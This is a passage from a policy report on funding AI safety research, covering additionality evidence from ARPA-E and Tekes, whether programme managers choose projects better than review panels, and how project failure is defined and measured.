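On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court changes it.

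The dispute concerned contracts for a finished product, so it is only indirect evidence about research grants. It does suggest which kinds of safety the Pentagon will pay for. In AI Forge, DARPA wants models that stop and ask their users for guidance, which leaves the military in charge. Anthropic's contracts let the company prohibit some uses, which the Pentagon would not accept. Researchers who take DARPA's money can expect it to support work on preventing accidents, but they should not count on being able to limit how the military uses the results.

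ARIA, ARPA-E, the NSF and Business Finland are civilian bodies, so people who object to military funding could still support an AI safety programme at one of them.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Safety research can also make AI more powerful, whoever pays for it. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to get AI systems to do what people want, and AI companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. Evaluations can do the same, because a test that shows where AI agents fail also shows developers what to improve. If public money brings more powerful AI sooner, society has less time to prepare for it, and a programme could do more harm than good even if every project in it succeeded.

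A funder can reduce this risk by comparing a project's safety benefits with its effect on the pace of AI development. Suppose a programme manager must choose between two projects. One would train AI agents to follow long instructions without drifting off task. It would prevent 100 serious accidents a year, but make agents so much more useful that companies would release the next generation six months sooner. The other would detect hidden backdoors in models, preventing 60 serious accidents a year and barely affecting the pace of development. A manager who looked only at accidents would choose the instruction-following project, while one who also valued the six months might choose backdoor detection.

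Thinking Machines applies similar reasoning to cybersecurity in its call for research. An AI model that can find a software flaw can help a defender fix it or an attacker exploit it. But the company suspects that some skills, such as detecting intrusions and strengthening systems, help defenders more, while others, such as evading detection, help attackers more. It wants researchers to find out whether training can improve the defensive skills with little effect on the offensive ones. Nobody knows yet to what extent this is possible. SecureBio observes that models' measured abilities in cybersecurity and biology have risen together, which suggests it may be hard to improve one ability without improving others.

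This way of choosing projects works only if the funder treats faster progress in AI capabilities as a drawback. DARPA wants more capable military technology, and Business Finland wants companies to export more. Their staff would normally see a more powerful AI system as a second benefit of a safety project. An agency that took the risk seriously would have to tell its programme managers to count faster progress against a project, and might ask applicants to explain who could use their results to build more powerful models.

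The size of the risk also depends on the project. Frontier companies spend so much on making their models more powerful that a typical $5 million safety grant is unlikely to change the pace much, unless it produces a technique as useful as learning from human feedback. Backdoor detection, independent tests and attempts to check other researchers' results are safer choices because they do less to improve a company's products, which also makes companies less likely to pay for them.

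## Would the work have been funded anyway?

If a public agency pays for safety work that a charity would otherwise have funded, taxpayers are buying something the world would have had anyway. Nobody can observe a world without the public money, so economists have to estimate how much it added, which they call its additionality. The best evidence comes from ARPA-E and Tekes, which paid for batteries, biofuels and Finnish industrial research, not AI safety.

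### How economists estimate additionality

One method compares winners with applicants who narrowly missed. Suppose an agency scores proposals out of 100 and funds everything above 70. A project that scored 71 is probably much like one that scored 69, so if the funded team later does better, the grant is the likely reason. This method requires an agency that keeps its scores and funds strictly by them, and enough projects near the cutoff. It also reveals little about the best proposals, which may have had other offers of funding.

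When too few applicants narrowly missed funding, economists look for firms that never received the money but resemble those that did in size, age and industry. They usually also compare how the two groups change over time. If funded firms grow from five researchers to seven while their matches grow from five to six, the estimated effect is one researcher. But economists can match firms only on recorded characteristics, which don't include a founder's ambition. Ambitious founders may be more likely both to apply for grants and to hire people, so the comparison could overstate the effect of the grant.

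A structural model is a set of equations for how firms and the agency make decisions. For example, a firm that spends heavily on a project without help must expect a good profit, so economists can infer the expected profit from its spending. They then recalculate the outcomes without the subsidy. Economists can use such a model to estimate the benefit to society, which they rarely attempt with the other methods, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the accuracy of the equations.

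### The GAO's study of ARPA-E

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, relied mainly on interviews and on evidence from applicants who narrowly missed funding. Its 2012 report, *Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Could Benefit from Information on Applicants' Prior Funding*, covers ARPA-E's first three funding rounds, in which the agency chose 121 projects from 4,788 applicants.

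Six venture capital firms told GAO that they generally avoid such projects because they do not fund tests of unproven ideas and because earlier energy investments had disappointed them. One said the industry prefers technologies that can reach the market in under three years. ARPA-E's own data fit this account, since 91 of the 121 projects rested on ideas that nobody had demonstrated in a laboratory. However, GAO picked the six firms because the industry's trade association said they knew about companies that ARPA-E had funded, so they were not a random sample.

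The more revealing evidence came from 33 applicants who met ARPA-E's criteria but missed out because the agency had too little money. GAO interviewed 22 of them. Eighteen had sought other funding, 13 from government or non-profit sources and five from private investors. By September 2011, two had raised venture capital for work very similar to their ARPA-E proposals. Another four had government or non-profit money, but had shifted their projects towards basic science to get it. The other 11 did not reply to GAO, and a search of a venture capital database found no new investment in any of them.

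Only five of the 22 had asked investors, and two of those five succeeded, so two out of 22 is not strong evidence that investors would not have paid. The others may have been right not to try, since 17 of the 22 told GAO they were unlikely to find money elsewhere for the project as proposed. GAO also checked less than 18 months after ARPA-E announced the awards, so some could have found investors later.

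GAO examined 18 winners that had venture capital before their awards. Six said ARPA-E's money paid for completely new research, and seven said it paid for major advances on earlier work. The other five would probably have done similar research anyway, but years later. Agrivida, which was modifying crops to make biofuel cheaper, said it had finished five years of laboratory work in one.

ARPA-E also tried to avoid paying for what investors would cover. One team asked for nearly $5 million for an almost full-scale demonstration of a way to store electricity. The agency gave it $750,000 for small-scale tests, because officials thought the private sector could fund the demonstration. A safety agency could do the same by paying for the research behind a test for AI agents and leaving the commercial version to a company.

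GAO concluded that private investors alone could not have funded most of the projects. Much of its evidence came from people who had received or hoped to receive ARPA-E money, and who therefore had reason to say it mattered. GAO therefore recommended asking applicants for letters from their investors explaining why they would not fund the work, and checking applicants' answers against venture capital databases.

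### The House staff's critical reading

The Republican staff of the House science committee read GAO's working papers and were less impressed. Their report appears with the chairman's opening statement in *A Review of the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Broun, 2012).

The staff concentrated on the 44 awards that went to small and medium-sized companies, because universities do not normally raise venture capital. They found five companies with earlier private money in addition to the 18 that GAO had identified. That made 23 out of 44, or 52 percent, compared with GAO's 18 out of 121, or 15 percent. The staff also judged that 12 of GAO's 18 companies had used the award to advance or speed up work that investors had already supported. One company had told ARPA-E there was a "good chance" that its investors would go ahead without the agency.

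The staff's best-known finding concerned eleven award winners that Vice President Joe Biden and the energy secretary, Steven Chu, had praised for attracting more than $200 million in private money after their awards. The staff found that ten already had private money before the awards, at least $78 million in all. The exception was Stanford University, so every company on the list already had other backers.

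That figure is less damaging than it looks. It includes $10 million that the battery company 24M received on the same day as its ARPA-E award, and the staff's table also lists that $10 million as later investment. One of 24M's investors told GAO that his firm would not have been confident enough to invest without ARPA-E. More generally, investors who like a company may still refuse to pay for its riskiest idea. The staff's finding does weaken the claim that ARPA-E's support caused the later investment, because companies that have already raised money often raise more.

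Among the near misses, 18 applicants had looked for funding elsewhere. The staff noted that half of them were either funded or still waiting for an answer. Three were waiting, so six, or a third, had been funded, most of them with public or non-profit money.

GAO's Frank Rusco answered questions about both readings at a U.S. House hearing in January 2012. He said no one could know for certain whether investors would have paid for any particular project, and called the disagreement "a matter of degree". ARPA-E's director, Arun Majumdar, said the agency had never funded an idea that the private sector had already funded.

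Much of the dispute is about whether speeding up research is a good use of public money. Broun thought the agency should fund only what nobody else would. But if funding produces a result five years earlier, that is additional too, and its value depends on what would have been lost by waiting.

### Twenty-five start-ups

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, followed companies for longer than GAO could. They compared the 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with three other groups:

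- start-ups that ARPA-E had turned down but publicly encouraged;
- start-ups funded by the Department of Energy's renewable energy office;
- other American clean-technology start-ups.

The data covered 1,287 companies, none more than five years old in 2010. The comparison accounted for each company's age, its line of business, and the patents and venture capital it had before 2010.

ARPA-E's start-ups later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times). Neither the rejected applicants nor the companies funded by the renewable energy office had this advantage, so public money alone does not explain it. ARPA-E's managers may have helped their companies invent more, or may have been good at spotting inventive companies. Goldstein and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

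They found that ARPA-E's companies had no clear business advantage over other clean-technology start-ups. These companies were not measurably more likely to survive, be acquired or go public, and they did not raise measurably more venture capital. They did better than the rejected applicants, who raised venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of other start-ups. One possibility is that ARPA-E attracts unusually risky companies and its support helps them catch up. Goldstein favoured this explanation in comments published by the University of Cambridge.

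The comparison with rejected applicants may make ARPA-E look more effective than it was. ARPA-E published the list of encouraged applicants partly to help them find partners, and the list covered only 18 percent of that year's rejected applications. A company that already had investors had less reason to appear on it.

A sample of 25 companies is too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the closest comparison, ARPA-E's companies raised an estimated 1.9 times as much venture capital as similar companies, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 5.1 times. Given that uncertainty, the difference would have been statistically significant only if they had raised about 2.7 times as much. The lack of a statistically significant difference is therefore weak evidence that ARPA-E did not help its companies commercially.

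A larger study of near misses did find a commercial benefit from public money. *Evaluation of Tekes R&D Funding for the European Commission* (Fornaro, Koski and colleagues, 2020) describes how the economist Sabrina Howell compared American energy start-ups just above and just below the cutoff for early-stage government grants. A grant almost doubled a start-up's chance of raising venture capital. Howell's results suggest that the grants helped by letting companies test prototypes they could not otherwise afford. Several ARPA-E winners had given GAO a different explanation, that their award worked as a "stamp of approval" for investors.

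### What Tekes's money added

In a much larger Finnish study, Fornaro and colleagues compared 347 companies that finished Tekes-funded projects between 2010 and 2014 with 684 that did research without Tekes funding. They matched the companies on size, age, industry, equipment and share of research staff, then compared how each group changed.

Tekes's support increased the number of research workers by about 16 percent, but the companies were small, so that was only 0.8 of an extra worker each. Excluding the subsidy, the companies' research spending rose by about 30 percent relative to their sales, so they were evidently not just replacing their own money with the state's.

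However, the subsidised companies were already spending over 40 percent more on research, relative to sales, in the year before Tekes first paid them. They may have applied because they were expanding. Compared with the three years just before the subsidy, the rise is closer to 20 percent than 30.

Fornaro and colleagues found no effect of the subsidies on productivity. They also found no sign that unsubsidized companies improved after hiring people from subsidized ones. Knowledge spreads in other ways too, so the research may still have had wider benefits. The researchers would have preferred to compare subsidized companies with rejected applicants, but matching would have left them with well under 100 companies a year.

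Elias Einiö's 2014 study avoided part of this problem by using differences in the government money available across Finnish regions. These differences meant that a company could get more money because of where it was, rather than because it was more promising. According to Fornaro and colleagues' survey of the research, Einiö found that subsidies increased companies' research spending and employment. Productivity did not improve immediately, but there were signs of long-run gains.

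It is harder to establish whether the extra research was worth paying for. *Estimating the Benefits of Targeted R&D Subsidies* (Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen, 2013) used a structural model and estimated that the return to society was 30 to 50 percent and that companies kept about 60 percent of the benefit. The model assumed that every company does some research and can easily borrow money for it.

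Takalo and colleagues dropped both assumptions in their 2024 paper, which used data on 6,077 firms. They estimated that, among firms that do research, subsidies and tax credits each raise spending by 30 to 50 percent compared with no support. Yet once they included the cost of applying, subsidies left Finland slightly worse off. Public money can therefore cause a lot of extra research without being worth what it costs.

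The wider benefits were estimated at 58 cents for each euro of research. This figure was inferred from the share of each project's cost that Tekes agreed to pay, which was taken to show how much benefit Tekes saw in the project. It therefore leaves out any benefit that Tekes overlooked or ignored. For AI safety research, an estimate made this way could miss almost all of the benefit, because most of it may go to people in other countries.

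### When the result is free to everyone

The methods apply to AI safety better than the measures of success do. A patent is a reasonable sign of success for a battery company, but a safety team that wants every laboratory to use its method will usually publish it rather than patent it. If Goldstein and colleagues had studied 25 safety projects in the same way, the most useful might have scored zero on this measure.

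Later investment can be a bad sign. If the team that built the hospital test for AI agents raises $20 million from venture capitalists, it may have found a way to charge for the test, in which case an investor might have funded the work from the start. The team may also have stopped publishing its best work. An agency that judged its projects by the money they attract would gradually move towards funding security products, which are the projects most likely to have been funded anyway.

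Better measures would include how many independent teams use a method, whether others can reproduce the result and whether a developer changed a model because of it. For a negative result, the agency could count the laboratories that dropped the approach. These measures are harder to collect than patent counts, and none shows by itself what would have happened without the grant.

Speed probably matters more in AI safety than in energy, because tests for AI agents go out of date quickly. Suppose the hospital test would prevent $40 million in accidents a year and go out of date three years from now, no matter who builds it or when. If a charity would have funded it a year later anyway, the public grant still prevents an extra $40 million in accidents. That is a very good return on a $5 million test, even though the House staff would have called it mere acceleration.

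GAO asked whether venture capitalists would have paid, but for most safety research without a product, the likely alternative funders are charities and frontier companies. When an agency pays for something a charity would have funded, the charity can spend its money on something else. If its next-best project is 70 percent as valuable, the public still gains 70 percent of the value it paid for. The loss is greater when the agency replaces a frontier company's own spending, because the company may use the money it saves to make its models more powerful.

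A high share of additional projects is not enough to justify a programme either. Fornaro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Takalo and others showing that funding may lead to no additional research in the projects with the largest wider benefits. An agency could also score very well on additionality by funding only proposals that nobody else wanted, but many of those might be bad ideas.

GAO's reasoning about investors applies strongly to alignment theory, negative results and open tests, which have even less commercial potential than an unproven battery. But neither ARPA-E's doubled patenting nor Tekes's 16 percent increase in research workers indicates how much extra safety research a public grant would produce.

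### A near-miss study for AI safety

A safety funder could measure its additionality directly if it planned the study before choosing its projects. Goldstein and colleagues and Fornaro and colleagues regretted that they could not use random assignment, which would remove the worry that winners were simply better. A funder with more good proposals than money can choose among them at random at little cost.

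Suppose the funder receives 300 proposals and can afford 80 grants of $500,000. The study could work like this:

1. Every applicant agrees to answer questions for two years, whether or not it wins, and states in advance what it will do if refused. The funder pays for the time this takes, since a third of GAO's near misses never replied.
2. Reviewers score all the proposals, and the funder keeps the scores.
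3. The funder pays for the best 40 outright. It fills the other 40 places by lottery from the next 80 proposals.
4. After one year and again after two, an outside team asks the 40 winners and 40 losers of the lottery whether the work happened, when, in what form and who paid.
5. Researchers who do not know which teams won judge the results, including negative ones. Someone first removes the funders' names from the papers.

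The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| After two years | Lottery winners | Lottery losers |
|---|---|---|
| Finished much as planned | 36 | 14 |
| Finished in a smaller or different form | 2 | 10 |
| Not done | 2 | 16 |

The grants would have produced 22 extra projects in their planned form. The funder spent $20 million on the lottery winners, so each extra project cost about $910,000, not $500,000. Because of chance alone, the true number of extra projects could be anywhere from about 15 to 29. With a quarter as many applicants, that range would be twice as wide relative to the number of grants, so small funders would do better to run a joint lottery.

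Who paid would matter as much as the totals. If charities funded most of the 14 unsuccessful applicants who finished as planned, the agency and the charities were competing for the same projects, and the charities had less left for others. If frontier companies funded most of them, the agency should be more willing to leave that kind of work to those companies. The dates would show how much time the grants saved.

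Other funders may take a refusal as a sign that the proposal was weak and reject it too, which would make the grants look more important than they were. The funder could reduce this problem by telling rejected applicants, and anyone they apply to next, that a lottery decided the outcome. The study would also miss tests that a frontier company had already built and kept private, unless companies agreed to disclose in confidence that they had them.

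An ARPA-style agency might resist a lottery because its programme managers want to choose the projects themselves. A manager could still choose the first 40 projects freely and draw up the list for the lottery. A funder that has already made its awards could at least follow up the people it turned down, and the unfunded applicants to Britain's Alignment Project would be a good group to start with. But without a lottery, the comparison would again mix the effect of the money with the reviewers' preferences.

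The lottery covers only proposals near the funding cutoff, so it would not show whether the best 40, which may have had several other offers, needed public money. But a government deciding whether to enlarge a programme mostly needs to know about the next projects on the list, because a bigger budget would fund those.

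## Whether programme managers choose better than review panels

Even if an agency funds only work that nobody else would pay for, it can still fund the wrong work. Most public research agencies let a panel of outside experts choose what to fund, while agencies on the ARPA model leave the choice to a programme manager.

### Two proposals

In traditional peer review, several experts score each proposal. The agency ranks the proposals by score and funds them from the top until the money runs out.

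Suppose three reviewers score two safety proposals out of 5. Proposal A, which would improve an existing benchmark for AI agents, gets 4, 4 and 4. Proposal B, which would try an unfamiliar way of detecting hidden goals in a model, gets 5, 5 and 1. A panel that ranks by average score chooses A, because it averages 4 and B averages about 3.7. A programme manager may choose B, because two of the three reviewers think it is excellent.

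Whether B is the better choice depends on why the third reviewer gave it a 1. The reviewer may know of a team that tried the same method last year and failed, or may dislike strange ideas. The average score is the same in either case, but a manager can call the reviewer and ask.

Reviewers also can't show on a five-point scale how much a proposal might achieve. If proposal A is almost certain to save other laboratories $6 million worth of work, and proposal B has a one in four chance of saving them $40 million, B is worth more on average, at $10 million, but the highest score a reviewer can give either one is 5.

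### What ARPA-E's managers chose

Outside reviewers score every full proposal to ARPA-E before a programme manager recommends which ones to fund, so the agency's records show where managers and reviewers disagreed. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals that the agency received between 2009 and 2015. On average, three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. The agency's director had the final say but nearly always accepted the manager's recommendation. ARPA-E selected 31 percent of the proposals.

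For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals would have won on scores alone. A programme on batteries for electric vehicles, for example, chose nine of 74 proposals, so they drew a line under the nine with the highest average scores. They call a project "promoted" if the manager picked it from below the line.

Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent were promoted, meaning that managers funded them even though a strict ranking by average review score would have excluded them. The share is 52 percent if proposals are ranked by their lowest score and 47 percent if they are ranked by their highest. It would have been about 69 percent if managers had ignored the scores completely, so they paid some attention to reviewers. Each extra point of average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, less than half the effect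 that strict ranking would have had.

When two proposals had the same average score, managers tended to choose the one that reviewers disagreed about. They responded to a proposal's highest score and largely ignored its lowest. Goldstein and Kearney's equations imply that ARPA-E was 8 to 32 percentage points more likely to fund proposal B than proposal A, depending on the equation. The evidence is stronger for the preference for a high top score than for the preference for disagreement. When Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, the first preference grew stronger and the second was no longer statistically significant.

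Managers also seemed to like ideas that reviewers called "creative". If one reviewer in three used the word, the proposal's chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher than its average score would predict. Goldstein and Kearney found no clear difference for "innovative", a much more common compliment, after adjusting for the score. But they tested 15 words, and "creative" appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, so luck may explain part of the result.

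In interviews, managers gave reasons for their choices that scores cannot capture. Many wanted several different routes to the same target, so a second excellent proposal for one kind of battery might lose to a weaker proposal for another kind. Outside reviewers typically read only about six proposals each, so they could not judge the whole set. Managers also discounted reviewers who were writing outside their field or who marked everyone harshly.

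### Whether the promoted projects did worse

Goldstein and Kearney then checked whether each finished project had produced a publication, a patent application or a commercial step such as private investment. Promoted projects did about as well as the others. Two of the 15 comparisons were exceptions, both for projects that fell below the line when ranked by their lowest score. These were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three results. One or two such differences could easily arise by chance in 15 comparisons.

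However, the estimates are imprecise. Projects promoted from a low average score were about 5 percentage points less likely to lead to a publication, but the plausible range runs from 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely, so a moderate disadvantage could have gone undetected.

A bigger difficulty is that the comparison includes only projects that managers approved. Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals they rejected would have turned out.

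Whether a manager chose better than a panel depends on how the proposals the manager refused would have done. Suppose a panel would fund the 30 proposals with the best scores. The manager instead funds 15 of those and 15 with lower scores, and six projects in each group succeed, for a total of 12. If three of the 15 high-scoring proposals the manager refused would have succeeded, the panel's list would have produced nine successes, and the manager chose better. If nine of them would have succeeded, the panel's list would have produced 15, and the manager chose worse. Goldstein and Kearney's results are consistent with either case.

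The study also covers only early results. ARPA-E hopes for a few very large successes, which may take decades to appear, and promoted projects could eventually produce more of these successes or more complete failures. Kearney invests for a firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E, although the paper's conclusions are cautious.

An earlier study by Goldstein and Venky Narayanamurti, *Simultaneous pursuit of discovery and invention in the US Department of Energy* (2018), did include projects that other offices had chosen. It examined the patents and publications from nearly 4,000 of the department's awards, and ARPA-E's performed well on both measures compared with those from other offices. But the advantage may have little to do with how ARPA-E's managers choose proposals, since they also supervise the projects.

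### Can anyone pick good alignment research?

Reviewers have a harder time agreeing on what good alignment research would achieve than on what a good battery would do, because they often have to guess how AI systems that do not exist yet will behave.

In August 2026, *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested how well people and AI models judge safety proposals. Starting from 93 real proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, an AI model wrote 135 new ones on similar questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four of them reading each proposal. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

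Baig and his co-authors then checked whether, given two proposals on the same question, a researcher in one pair preferred the same proposal as the researchers in the other pair. The researchers agreed 53 percent of the time before the discussions, hardly better than chance, and 49 percent afterwards. Agreement improved only where the first researcher reported strong confidence, from 59 to 68 percent. It reached 83 percent when that researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, but only 18 pairs met both conditions.

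For their final test, Baig and colleagues allowed comparisons between proposals on different questions and kept only the clear cases, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that other experts would agree with the recorded preference 77 percent of the time. A funder cannot keep only the clear cases, so the 53 percent is a better guide to what a review panel would face.

Real panels might still do better than that. The proposals all came from one AI model and had already passed several rounds of filtering, so they may have been unusually similar in quality. The researchers also had only about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. A programme manager who spends months on a programme can check much more.

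Recordings of the discussions suggest that the extra time would help with some disagreements more than others. In 17 percent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know about earlier work. More careful reading would settle most of those. Experts could argue for a long time about the 23 percent that came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and the 21 percent that came from different views of how much importance, practicality and novelty should count.

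The reviewers could also agree and still be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals, and ten researchers from two closely connected organisations could share the same mistaken ideas. TASTE therefore offers no evidence that a manager would pick better alignment research than a panel. It does suggest that small differences in average score mean very little, so an agency loses little by departing from the ranking.

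AI models are not yet an alternative to programme managers or review panels. In the same test, they agreed with the experts' preferences 41 to 60 percent of the time, and only the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, did better than chance. Models also changed their judgments when they saw the same two proposals in the opposite order. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and his co-authors think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

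Models are much better at choosing experiments once someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts on eight AI research tasks with less than half the computing time for experiments. A programme manager could reasonably ask a model how a funded team should spend its next month, but should not let it decide which teams to fund.

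### Caution and discretion

Critics have complained for decades that peer review favours safe ideas. Goldstein and Kearney's survey of the evidence includes an experiment in which reviewers systematically marked down more novel proposals. It also covers a study of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, which found that grants with better review scores led to more publications and citations. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and found the scores useful only for the very best proposals. If that also holds in AI safety, a panel can spot a few outstanding projects but has little basis for ranking the rest.

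A manager who favours bold ideas may overlook a plan to check whether another laboratory's method works, which is useful but rarely exciting. Three reviewers might all give that plan a 4, so a panel could be more likely to fund work that produces negative results.

The greatest danger of giving managers discretion in alignment is that one person's theory determines what a whole programme funds. A manager who believes that mathematical proof is the only route to safe AI could spend $50 million on ten versions of that idea, and all ten would fail if the idea were wrong. ARPA-E's managers had some protection against this because they could try several technologies against the same numerical target, but much of alignment has no such target. An agency could hire two or three managers with rival theories and give each a separate budget, which would cost more in salaries but make the agency less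 dependent on any one theory being right.

Programme managers are also hard to hold to account for their choices. A researcher whose top-ranked proposal was rejected will want a better explanation than that the manager preferred another one. The problem is more serious at ARIA, which is exempt from freedom of information law, and wherever a manager has ties to a company that stands to gain. A manager who leaves after three years will usually be gone before anyone knows which choices were bad, though Goldstein and Kearney see an advantage in short appointments, because managers have no long career at the agency to protect by avoiding risks.

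ARPA-E collects reviews but lets its managers overrule them, which is a partial remedy. A safety agency could do the same and require a written reason whenever a manager passes over a higher-scoring proposal. Outsiders could then count how often this happened and see who benefited.

Letting a programme manager choose projects seems most defensible for evaluation programmes, where the manager can set a target and others can check whether a project met it. In alignment theory, there is no target and experts disagree about the basics, so an agency should spread the decisions among more people.

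### Golden tickets and lotteries

A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer fund a proposal whatever the other reviewers think. IFP recommends that agencies try golden tickets and give talented programme officers more power over funding. Proposal B would be funded if either of its admirers used a ticket on it. The panel would still choose most of the projects.

Golden tickets spread discretion among dozens of people with different theories. They may also draw out reviewers' most useful judgments, because a reviewer with only one ticket has reason to save it for a proposal they are confident in. In TASTE, only strongly confident judgments got much agreement from other experts. Reviewers could abuse their tickets by backing friends, so the agency would need to bar them from backing people they work with.

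In a lottery, the agency rejects proposals below a minimum standard and picks the winners at random from the rest. This loses little if experts cannot reliably tell which of the remaining proposals are better, and it saves them the time they would spend trying. It also stops any one theory from dominating the choice. The main weakness is that if the minimum standard is too low, researchers can submit many hasty proposals and hope one is drawn.

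### A trial of the methods

Buck (2022), in *Advice for New Scientific Funders*, urged ARIA and several new American funders to "create variation", so that they would not find themselves years later unsure whether they had made any difference. A safety funder could do this by letting several methods choose from the same proposals. With the same 300 proposals and 80 grants of $500,000 as in the near-miss study, the trial might run as follows:

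1. Forty-five reviewers read 20 proposals each, so that every proposal gets three scores.
2. Each method produces a list of 45 proposals. One list has the highest average scores, and a programme manager who has read the reviews picks another. For the third, each reviewer uses one golden ticket, choosing again if someone has already taken the proposal. The fourth is a random draw from everything above the minimum standard.
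3. The funder picks 20 proposals at random from each list and pays for them. If it picks the same proposal from two lists, it pays once and counts the result for both.
4. All the teams get the same supervision, from someone other than the manager who made the second list. Otherwise the manager might work harder to help favourites.
5. Three years later, experts judge how useful the results were, without knowing which method chose each project.

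This design would fill the gap in Goldstein and Kearney's study, because the other lists would fund some proposals that the manager rejected. The lottery would serve as a baseline. If the manager's projects did no better than those picked by lottery, the agency could stop paying the manager to choose projects, though it might still want the manager to supervise them.

Twenty projects per method would be enough to detect only a very large difference. If half of one method's projects proved useful and 30 percent of another's did, the margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 30 points. With 100 projects per method, it would fall to about 13 points, but testing all four methods would cost $200 million. Several funders could share the trial, or it could be limited to comparing the manager and the panel, for $100 million.

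Even a trial with 100 projects per method could miss the rare breakthroughs that matter most to supporters of the ARPA model. If one project in 500 produces a breakthrough worth more than all the others combined, a method's 100 projects would probably not include one, and the method that picked the safest projects could look best.

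## How often funded projects fail, and what failure means

A funder has to decide what counts as failure before it can say which way of choosing projects works best. ARPA-E's records from its first six years can give a failure rate of 6 percent or 91 percent, depending on the definition.

### Four meanings of failure

When people say that a research project failed, they may mean any of four things:

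- a missed milestone, when the team has not done what it promised by an agreed date;
- termination, when the funder ends the project early;
- no transition, when nobody takes over the result and uses it;
- no public benefit, when the project leaves society no better off.

A project can miss its milestones and still produce something useful, or meet them all and produce something nobody wants. For example, a team may finish a test for AI agents six months late, but hospitals may then use the test for years.

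ARPA-E's managers rate every project by colour each quarter. Green means it is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed major milestones and may not recover. According to the National Academies, 91 percent of projects were rated yellow or red in at least one quarter, and 39 percent were rated red at least once.

Termination was much rarer. The National Academies reported 25 early terminations among 440 completed projects, or about 6 percent, but the same chapter elsewhere gives the number of completed projects as 234. If all 25 belonged to that smaller group, the rate would be about 11 percent. Either way, ARPA-E let most of the projects that had a red quarter continue.

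The best figures on transition come from 165 finished projects, costing $393 million, that Goldstein and Kearney examined in their study of how managers choose. By early 2016, 68 percent had not taken a commercial step. This is a generous measure of transition, since raising private money counts as a commercial step even if the company never finds a user. Only 25 percent of the projects had no publication, patent application or commercial step, and just 8 percent had all three.

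The count also depends on which companies the agency tracks. An ARPA-E spokesperson told Physics Today that the study of its 25 start-ups had missed companies that grew out of university projects.

Nobody has a figure for public benefit. Jennifer Gerbi, ARPA-E's acting director from 2021 to 2023, writes in *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* (Issues in Science and Technology) that measurable impact may be 20 or more years away.

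### When ARPA-E changes or stops a project

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used ARPA-E's internal records to study how managers change ongoing projects. Managers often changed projects, especially their timelines. Azoulay and colleagues report that managers expanded projects more often than they cut them. Among the 165 finished projects, the average length grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and the average award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

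Well-rated projects were likely to get bigger budgets, and projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. All but three of the terminated projects were rated red when they ended. Managers responded more to poor performance than to strong performance, so their supervision did more to limit losses than to expand successful projects. This is a weakness in an agency that expects a few large successes to make up for the rest.

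Projects that ARPA-E had cut back were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. Perhaps managers correctly spotted the weak projects, or perhaps the cuts themselves hurt the projects. To find out, ARPA-E would have to leave some struggling projects uncut and see what happened.

The quarterly ratings give some idea of how patient a manager should be. A red project had a 34 percent chance of being yellow or green the next quarter. If that chance never changed, 56 percent of red projects would improve within two quarters and 81 percent within a year. Waiting costs about $220,000 a quarter for an average project. However, these figures make patience look better than it is, because they exclude projects that ARPA-E stopped. A project can also turn green because the manager made its milestones easier. ARPA-E added or deleted milestones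 in at least 45 percent of projects, and its database did not record changes to a milestone's target or date.

Managers may also have personal reasons not to stop a project. Gerbi points out that the project's leader may be the manager's colleague, former employer or possible future employer. This would be a common problem in a field as small as AI safety. She thinks managers find it easier to close a project when they can move the money to a better one.

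### What termination rates leave out

A low termination rate can mean that an agency is continuing to fund failing projects. ITIF's *Across the “Second Valley of Death”* (2017) warns of a "technology pork barrel", in which such projects survive because they bring money to a particular area. DARPA also kept a failing programme, Project AGILE, going for about a decade. *The DARPA Model*, a book of essays on the agency, calls this research on fighting insurgents in Vietnam "an ignominious failure".

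A termination does not always mean that the research went badly. The Business Download reported that a list of Energy Department cancellations from October 2025 included five ARPA-E awards worth $46.26 million. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered the department to restore seven grants worth nearly $28 million, after finding that it had singled out recipients because of their location, according to Latitude Media. ARIA's cancellation of its planned AI safety non-profit would also count as a termination, whatever the reason. An agency that publishes its termination rate should therefore also publish the reasons for the terminations.

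### Where DARPA's failure rates come from

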